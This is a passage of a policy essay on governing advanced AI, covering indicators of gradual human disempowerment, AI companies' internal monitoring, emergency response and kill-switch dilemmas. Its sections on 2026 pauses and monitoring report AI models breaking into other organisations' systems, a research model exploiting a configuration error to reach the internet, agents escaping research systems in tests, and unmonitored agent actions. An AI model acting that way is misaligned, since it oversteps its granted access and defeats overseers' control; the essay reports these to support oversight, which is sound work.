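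This silence was often deliberate. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. Lawfare reports that military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in late 2023. Cutting off talks removes the channel just when relations are worst, but governments are tempted to do it because it is an easy and visible way to punish a rival.

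Some Chinese officials have also compared safety rules for encounters at sea to seat belts for speeding drivers. They would prefer American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast, and rules that make patrols safer may encourage more of them. This helps explain why, as CNAS notes, incidents have continued despite agreements between the two countries in 1998 and 2014. In the Cold War, by contrast, the American and Soviet navies sailed close to each other all over the world, and both wanted fewer collisions. Still, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, argued in 2020 for measures on military AI modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, according to CNAS.

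The channels that lasted were useful even when there was no crisis. Operators staffed the Moscow link around the clock and would have noticed within an hour if the other side had stopped replying. American and Soviet naval officers continued their yearly reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The reviews got little publicity, so neither government had much to gain by cancelling them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 would be more likely to survive a crisis if duty officers tested it every day and used it for minor incidents.

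Each government should also set rules for its own systems that work even if the other side doesn't answer the phone. In the strait, both navies could program their boats to back away and hold fire whenever they lose contact with their operators, and A could forbid its cyber agent to touch any network it had not mapped.

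## How would the world notice a slow loss of control?

If AI gradually took over the work of companies and governments, thirty years might pass without an event as obvious as a naval incident, because no single handover of a task would justify a call to another government. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might not detect these small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. To notice in time, states would have to measure human influence over many years and in ways that allow comparison between countries.

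### Why incident reports would miss it

Reporting rules in Europe and California apply to events, such as a death or an attack on infrastructure. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A welfare office that lets an AI system decide every claim, lawfully and with few mistakes, has nothing to report under any of these laws.

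*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing condition" for a continuing harm that is spread over many people and has no specific start or end. One of its examples is psychological harm from chatbots. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show warning signs of serious problems such as psychosis or mania. The paper's own criterion on spread would trigger a permanent alarm for this harm, while a rule triggered only by a single severe case would miss most of it.

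A gradual loss of human influence is also an ongoing condition, but it is harder to spot than psychosis. People with psychosis turn up in hospitals, whereas someone whose vote and labour matter slightly less than they did last year may feel no different, or may even be richer.

### Borrowing from bank supervision

Banks lose money to fraud every day, so they compare their losses with a normal level and raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to each important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues want tolerance thresholds for AI too. Each threshold would be an agreed level or rate of change of a measured harm beyond which action is due, so the alarm would depend on an abnormal change in the harm rather than its existence.

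They propose three steps, in this order:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts users at risk and Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", so nobody can add up or compare their figures. Bank supervisors could monitor tolerances only after banks had started to sort their losses into the same categories.
2. Measure continuously, instead of publishing an occasional study.
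3. Set the thresholds, for example a sudden jump, a sustained rise, or a fixed level that the harm must not exceed.

If governments start with the third step, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

The comparison with banking has limits. A bank wants to know how much it is losing to fraud, but a developer loses nothing when its customers become dependent on its product, so it has less reason to measure that dependence. A bank can also recover from a bad year, whereas people may be unable to reverse a loss of influence past some unknown point. Thresholds would therefore have to be set well short of any plausible estimate of that point.

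### What to measure

Along with their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of popular content created mainly by people rather than AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed set of 14 metrics for AI companies. The list below combines some of these measures with others that follow from the disempowerment argument.

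| Domain | Indicator | Who holds the data | Can countries compare it? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Statistical offices | Largely | Wages may rise before they collapse |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP | Nobody yet, though AI and cloud companies know their sales | Not until statisticians agree on a definition | Very cheap AI could do much of the work and earn little |
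| Economy | Share of business AI use in which AI does the whole task | AI companies | Partly, since countries use different products | Trivial and important tasks count equally |
| State | Share of tax revenue that comes from people's work | Finance ministries | Yes | Ageing and tax reforms also change it |
| State | Share of decisions on benefits, visas and taxes that a person makes | Ministries and courts | Poorly | Officials may approve whatever the system recommends |
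| State | Complexity of legislation | Parliaments | Mainly over time within one country | Laws were getting longer before AI |
| Culture | Share of widely seen content that people mainly created | Online platforms | Partly | Nobody can reliably detect AI text, and many works are mixed |
| Culture | Share of chatbot conversations in which users hand over their judgement | AI companies | Only if companies use the same test | Users differ in how much they confide |
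| AI development | Share of research that AI leads | AI companies | Between companies, if they use one scale | Companies rate themselves |
| AI development | Share of AI-made research and code with defects, by how closely people checked it | AI companies | Between companies | Defects that nobody finds count as zero |

The tax indicator follows most directly from the claim that governments listen to citizens because they need them. In OECD countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue. If that share fell to a fifth while taxes on AI companies made up the difference, governments would depend far less on their citizens' work, even if citizens were still comfortable.

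Official approvals are the easiest figures to misread, because a person who signs 400 AI recommendations a day exercises little judgment over each one. An auditor can test how well officials review recommendations by inserting some that are plainly wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Chan and colleagues suggest a version for AI companies, in which a team instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed test environment and records how often the company's monitoring catches it.

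Figures from AI companies can also suggest trends that aren't there. In February 2025, Anthropic classed 43% of Claude use as automation, where the AI does the task directly, and 57% as collaboration, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* later reported that businesses automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude. This doesn't necessarily mean that delegation doubled, because the second figure covers only businesses that connect Claude to their own software, a setup that lends itself to automation.

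Comparing countries is harder still. Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much. A low figure may mean that people delegate little to AI, or that they delegate to another company's product. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its data provide almost no information about roughly a sixth of the world's population.

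### One and a half million conversations

The largest attempt so far to measure loss of influence among individual users comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* Two of the four, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could

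- distort the user's beliefs about reality,
- replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or
- lead the user to hand over important personal decisions.

They call this disempowerment "potential", because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does next.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
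| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had in fact adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had in fact acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The last group included people who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then regretted sending it because it did not sound like them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

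To look for a trend, the team also rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these possible causes. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse.

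This study measures something narrower than gradual loss of control. A worker whom AI has made redundant may never talk to a chatbot, and somebody who lets a chatbot write all their messages can still vote and go on strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who work without it, a growing share of the economy's output may reflect nobody's values. That is plausible, but their data cannot test it. The study is more useful for showing that a company can take this kind of measurement within a week. The team has published its instructions to the rating models, so other developers could repeat the measurement.

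### How small a rise could anyone detect?

Suppose a company finds severe cases in 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, which makes 1,500 cases. The count will vary by chance from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about √1,500, or 39. About 95% of samples would therefore contain between 1,424 and 1,576 cases. (The same formula closely reproduces the margin that Sharma and colleagues give for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%.)

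A year later, the company takes a second sample of the same size. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(1,500 + 1,500), or about 55 cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the rise must be about 2.8 times that, or 154 cases. The smallest rise the company could reliably detect is therefore about 10%, from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000. If the cases came from people who each had four such conversations, the standard deviation would double and the smallest detectable rise would be about 20%.

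Sample size is therefore not the main obstacle, but changes in the rating model could be. If a new version wrongly flagged one more conversation in every 10,000, it would add 150 cases, which is almost exactly the smallest rise that could be detected. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is far too imprecise to rule out such an error. A company would also have to run each new rating model on an old sample. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, which protects users' privacy but makes this difficult. It could ask some users for permission to keep theirs.

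A threshold should be higher than the smallest detectable rise, or chance alone will often trigger it. If governments set it at a 25% rise, they must also decide which earlier figure to compare the new one with. A rate that rises by 5% every quarter would never trigger the threshold if compared with the previous quarter, but eventually would if compared with a fixed baseline.

| Time since the start | Cases per 1,000 | Rise since the previous quarter | Rise since the start |
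|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.22 | 5% | 22% |
| 15 months | 1.28 | 5% | 28% |
| 5 years | 2.65 | 5% | 165% |
| 10 years | 7.04 | 5% | 604% |

A regulator who compares each quarter with the previous one will never see a 25% rise, even after the rate has increased sevenfold. If the regulator instead compares each quarter with a fixed starting point, the rise will cross that threshold after 15 months. If the rule requires two high readings in a row, to guard against a fluke, the regulator will have to act after 18 months.

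Statistics can show how low a threshold can be set, but not how much harm people should tolerate. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100,000 severe cases daily. Some governments might reasonably consider that intolerable even if the rate doesn't rise.

### How much AI research does AI lead?

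In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

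The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads is an important indicator, because if people lose influence over AI development, they will find it harder to keep influence elsewhere. But the jump to 26% may exaggerate the change. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other work records, and they may give Claude too much credit. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. AL4 also covers everything from careful supervision to a quick glance.

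Companies' estimates of this sort can differ widely from outsiders'. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an Anthropic model probably didn't quadruple the productivity of the company's staff. Its low-confidence guess is that the model made their work about 1.55 times as fast.

Anthropic's monitoring figures may be a better measure of human control than the 26%. In August, around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people received about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Machines therefore did nearly all of the supervising. This may be safe if those 50 are the transcripts that most need human review. To find out, Anthropic would need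 to know how many serious faults get past each level of checking, which is one of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose. They call the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets the "oversight gap".

Outsiders cannot work this out because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public tests of AI models do not show how much the models speed up AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. With that access, they could check the ratings. For information that companies consider too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. The reports could cover how far companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions and how often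 AI systems try to subvert their research.

### Who could assess the evidence?

Two international groups already review AI research regularly. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and around 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The group published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The reports summarise evidence and do not recommend policies.

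Its 2026 report covers active loss of control in one chapter and parts of the slow scenario in others, including effects on jobs and early evidence that reliance on AI weakens people's critical thinking. It does not track whether these changes together are reducing human influence.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field, and to report every year without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments discussed it in Geneva, and its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and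 Regulation*.

The panel's seven subjects include the economy, democracy, culture and personal autonomy, so it could assess gradual loss of control as a whole. It has so far said more about controlling AI systems than about people's declining influence. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports the panel's warning that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel also warns that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a good reason to start measuring now, because against a baseline set in 2035, whatever people had already lost would look normal.

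Both groups depend on other people's research, and neither can make a company open its records. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field has the same difficulty. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up. Somebody would have to collect comparable figures before either group could assess them.

### What measures of democracy can teach

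The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has collected such figures on democracy, which is also hard to measure. It asks several experts on each country the same detailed questions, such as how freely judges and journalists can work. Some experts mark more strictly than others, so they also rate invented countries, which helps a statistical model correct for the difference. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with each score. Its data cover about 200 countries and go back as far as 1789.

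V-Dem's researchers also have a rule for recognising slow decline. They score electoral democracy from 0 to 1 and look for a yearly fall of at least 0.01, but count it as an episode of decline only if the score eventually drops by 0.1 or more. An accumulated loss of that size is usually not due to chance, though a change of 0.01 may be. An index of human influence could use a similar rule.

Expert opinion can also be misleading. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Whoever compiles an index of human influence should therefore combine expert scores with objective measures such as tax revenue, and investigate when the two disagree.

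V-Dem's existing democracy scores could not replace a new index, because a country might keep fair elections and independent courts, and so score well, while its elected officials decided less and less. Experts would need to answer new questions, such as whether a ministry could overrule the AI system it relies on and how long it could work without that system.

### Would people game the indicators?

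People have a reason to manipulate a figure once it has consequences. EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that that year's deficit would be around 12.5%. The previous government had forecast 3.7%. The final figure was above 15%.

An AI company that wanted to stay below a limit on AI-led research could have employees click "approve" more often, so that the same work counted as collaboration. Employees who were really directing the work would spend more time on it and catch more planted errors than those who only clicked "approve", so the company would find it harder to manipulate several indicators at once. Chan and colleagues also consider their metrics most useful in combination. After the Greek scandal, the EU gave its statistical office stronger powers to audit national accounts, and AI figures would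 need auditors too. Some manipulation would continue, but Greece's partners were better off with a bad figure that somebody could expose than with no figure at all.

### What if people choose to delegate?

A harder objection is that people may hand decisions to AI because they want to, and nobody has a right to call this a loss. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They think that deferring to somebody is not harmful in itself, and that a person who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

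*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from losing control over them. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. The danger is that they keep this authority on paper after losing the means to use it. Indicators should therefore focus more on whether people could take decisions back than on how many they have given away. A hospital, for example, could run one ward without AI for a day each year and record what went wrong. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

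This does not fully answer the objection, since a well-informed public might vote for a dependence it could not reverse. Voters could make that choice knowingly only if someone had measured what they were giving up. In Critch's story of the automated companies, nobody makes such a choice, because each firm delegates to keep up with the others.

### Would anyone have to act?

Governments can ignore a threshold they have agreed to. France and Germany both broke the EU's 3% limit on budget deficits in the early 2000s, and in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend the deficit procedure against them. A threshold for human influence would be easier to ignore, because breaching it would cause no visible crisis and the countries that did so might have the fastest-growing economies.

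The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how states can connect measurement to decisions. Its members must review their controls at least every four years, based on expert assessments. A two-thirds vote can then tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, even for members who voted against the change. A treaty on AI could require governments to meet within 90 days of a breach, and could apply a modest measure, such as a pause on further automation of court decisions, unless they voted to stop it. States could then agree to the treaty before they understand the problem well enough to agree on a remedy.

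They would need support from the United States and China, however. According to dpa-AFX, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries develop nearly all the leading models. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments. Without American support, the panel can learn and publish only what companies choose to disclose, though voters, unions and courts can still use that information to press their own governments.

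## What must companies be able to do in an emergency?

Governments can order an AI system shut down, but private companies run most of the computers and networks it depends on. Each company sees only part of an incident and can stop only what it controls.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | Rough speed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Inputs, outputs and often the reasoning of models it runs | Accounts, models, training runs | About an hour after an alarm | Wherever it runs the model, but not where others run stolen or open copies |
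| Cloud or data-centre operator | Who rents the computers, and how much power and traffic they use | Accounts, machines, whole buildings | Minutes, once it decides | Countries where it has data centres |
| Network operator | Which addresses exchange traffic, but seldom the content | Connections to particular addresses or customers | Minutes to hours | Its own network |
| Domain-name operator | Who registered a name | Any name under the ending it runs, such as .org | Hours, or weeks if it needs a court order | Worldwide, for those names |
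| Security firm or software maker | Activity on customers' computers | Programs on those computers | Hours to send an update, months for most customers to install it | Wherever its customers are |

If thieves run a stolen model on rented computers, the cloud provider knows who is paying for the chips but usually not what is running on them. The developer would recognise its model but has no view of what those chips are running. Zhang and colleagues suggest that computing providers watch for signs of an AI system copying itself and cut off the hardware it needs. Developers could also give providers digital fingerprints of the stolen files to search for, though a thief could defeat this by encrypting or slightly changing the files.

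The hour for developers is a target OpenAI has set itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. Staff then have the rest of the hour to rule out a false alarm. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

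### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July attack on Hugging Face; some resumed fairly quickly, others were still on hold on 18 August |
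| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |

A company can evidently stop quickly if it wants to, but knowing when to restart is harder. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its systems before it restarted its largest run. In September a research model nevertheless used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously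 unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It had promised to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

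OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its first pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in its post on alignment and security. Neither company was legally required to coordinate with the other. OpenAI also had no obligation to tell the White House that it was delaying its Astra model, but did so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

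Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that it cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses training alone may fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer.

### Why would companies underinvest in a joint response?

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how to respond together if prevention fails. He argues that companies underinvest in joint response because many people share the benefits, while the costs fall on the companies that slow development or keep staff on standby. Managers may also resist firm plans because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

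As a hypothetical example, suppose a joint emergency team costs $10 million a year and prevents $60 million of expected damage. Without the team, six AI companies would each bear $4 million of that damage, and everyone else would bear the remaining $36 million. No company would pay $10 million to save itself $4 million. If all six shared the cost, each would pay about $1.7 million and come out ahead. But a company that refused to join would avoid its $4 million loss without paying anything, as long as the other five still paid $2 million each.

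Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players wanted to avoid catastrophe, but their contributions collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for it was. AI companies disagree about where the threshold lies for AI and can't tell what their rivals would do on reaching it.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could discover, for example, that a developer expects a cloud provider to cut off a customer within an hour, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

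Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans. The registry would still be useful if only some companies joined, since each would know more about what the others would do.

### Existing networks

Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team, or CERT, in 1988, after a self-copying program called a worm disrupted much of the early internet. Most countries now have a national team that collects incident reports, warns possible victims and helps them recover. In 1990 several teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has hundreds of members in about 100 countries. FIRST can't give its members orders, but it helps them find trusted contacts abroad and maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients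 may share a message.

Information sharing and analysis centres do similar work within an industry. American financial firms founded theirs in 1999. Members report signs of attacks, and the centre can remove the victim's name before it warns the others.

The closest equivalent for advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement.

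Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the first year of the information-sharing agreement led to concrete security improvements, but gives no figures. It leaves incident response mainly to the affected developer. The agreement would help companies recognise a danger, but it does not commit them to stopping it together. Hugging Face, OpenAI's victim in July, is not a member, so the agreement gave OpenAI no channel for warning it. A gradual loss of human influence fits none of the agreement's three categories.

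### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to infect Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Whoever wrote the worm could send it instructions by registering one of these names. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, so they could predict the list and register the names first.

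Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domain endings formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009. They had learned from an earlier case, described in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The security firm FireEye had registered the domain names used by Srizbi, another network of infected computers, but could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. One company was paying to protect everybody, which is the problem Mengesha describes. Buying Conficker's domain names would also have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to CircleID (2009), but ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees, and most registration companies charged nothing.

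The worm's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under 116 endings. The group had less than three weeks to get help from operators in over 100 countries, and most agreed. The Chinese operator, which had close ties to the government, had already blocked names under its ending soon after being asked in the earlier effort. Others wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and a few said complying would break their countries' rules.

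On 1 April the group blocked every name. The block had to be nearly complete because each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If the group had blocked 99.9% of them and the author had registered the remaining 50, a computer choosing at random would have had about a 40% chance of reaching one that day (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The effort had serious failures. In March the group missed two or three domain names through human error, and infected computers used them to download the new version. Nearly a million computers upgraded in all. A week after 1 April, another version spread directly between infected computers, without using domain names. The group never identified the author, and it failed to clean up most infected machines. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* reports that over seven million were still infected in late October 2009.

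By November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organisations, and automatic checks confirmed that each domain name was blocked before the worm could use it, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). But many members were volunteers with other jobs, and they were becoming exhausted. Some national operators said they would stop blocking names for the worm's newer version because of the cost.

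The response to the Conficker worm shows that companies can organise worldwide without a treaty, even across the divide between the United States and China. But large-scale coordination began only about ten weeks after the first infections. The defenders also knew months in advance which domain names the worm would try, whereas an AI agent could choose its next server without following a predictable list.

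### State direction or voluntary networks?

The Rendon Group found that the American government contributed little to the effort against Conficker. One participant described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The volunteers had the technical skill and already knew each other, so they could adapt whenever the worm changed. Foreign operators might also have been more suspicious of a request from Washington than of one from the volunteers.

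But nobody could force members to do their jobs or operators to cooperate. In an AI emergency, one uncooperative cloud provider might be enough to keep the system running. A government can issue binding orders, pay for staff and protect companies from lawsuits when they obey.

China gives the state a larger role. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to have safety policies that would serve prevention and monitoring. Each company would say which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it will add as its models approach them. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies have failed to do so, including all three Chinese signatories, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

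The proposal would still do little for joint response. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. China's handling of OpenClaw is a better example of what a state can add during an incident. This AI agent spread quickly through the country's technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national computer emergency response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and important data.

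Letting governments direct the response is risky too. When China joined the effort against Conficker, some analysts said it took over domain names that already had owners without first checking whether the owners were legitimate. A government could also use emergency powers to weaken a company it disliked. American companies can't count on their government to lead, since Condon reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

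It would probably be better for companies to run the network and for governments to support it with money, legal protection and orders to those who refuse to cooperate. The network need not be expensive. Members of the Conficker group recommended a permanent staff of two or three people to keep track of the volunteers' work.

### What could companies lawfully share?

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The Frontier Model Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year defining what the companies could share, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. An agreement to stop training at the same time would be legally riskier than sharing warnings, because a court might see it as a cartel limiting supply. Governments could solve this by exempting short pauses during a declared emergency.

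Companies also worry that a warning will become evidence against them. A 2015 American law protected them when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025. It was unclear whether the law would cover a company's report that its own model had misbehaved. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information voluntarily should not trigger a legal duty to report it, or companies will share less. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would also benefit from lighter reporting duties. A fair compromise would protect the warning from use in court without excusing the company from any report it is already required to make.

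Trade secrets should be a smaller obstacle in the first hours, because useful warnings and shutdown requests don't have to include the model's weights or training methods.

A company that operates in several countries may receive conflicting orders. One government might tell it to delete every copy of a model while another tells it to keep them as evidence. In 2013 an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute lasted until Congress changed the law in 2018. Governments would have to agree beforehand whose order comes first, perhaps by letting the country where the computers are located decide what happens to them for the first day.

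Sharing information between American and Chinese companies is hardest. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and American members have reportedly used it to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals that copy their models, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. FIRST includes China's national CERT but suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so an American company that privately warned a Chinese one about such a flaw would also be informing the government.

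American and Chinese companies can still share information about flaws that both need to fix. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and the public fix protects Chinese companies as well as American ones. In an emergency, the two countries' national computer emergency response teams could pass on server addresses and file fingerprints without revealing how either country's models work. But if the governments suspected each other of an attack, they might forbid even that, and companies would have to rely on what was already public.

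## Where do preparations for one scenario harm another?

Preparing for one kind of AI catastrophe can make another more likely or more harmful. A switch that could stop a runaway AI could also help a state hurt a rival, and powers that a parliament grants for a brief emergency may still be in force twenty years later. The functions described so far create six such conflicts, some much easier to resolve than others.

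### A shutdown switch is also a weapon

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees, and to comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

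The government lifted the ban later that month, but European politicians remembered it. The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk* quotes Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, who said the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". In July the State Department told its diplomats to reply that there was no government "magic button".

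China had a similar worry about hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia said its chips had no such feature. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors’*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this because it wants to sell chips in China, but a single mechanism inside millions of chips would be an attractive target. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default, so a rival could cause a shutdown just by damaging the breaker.

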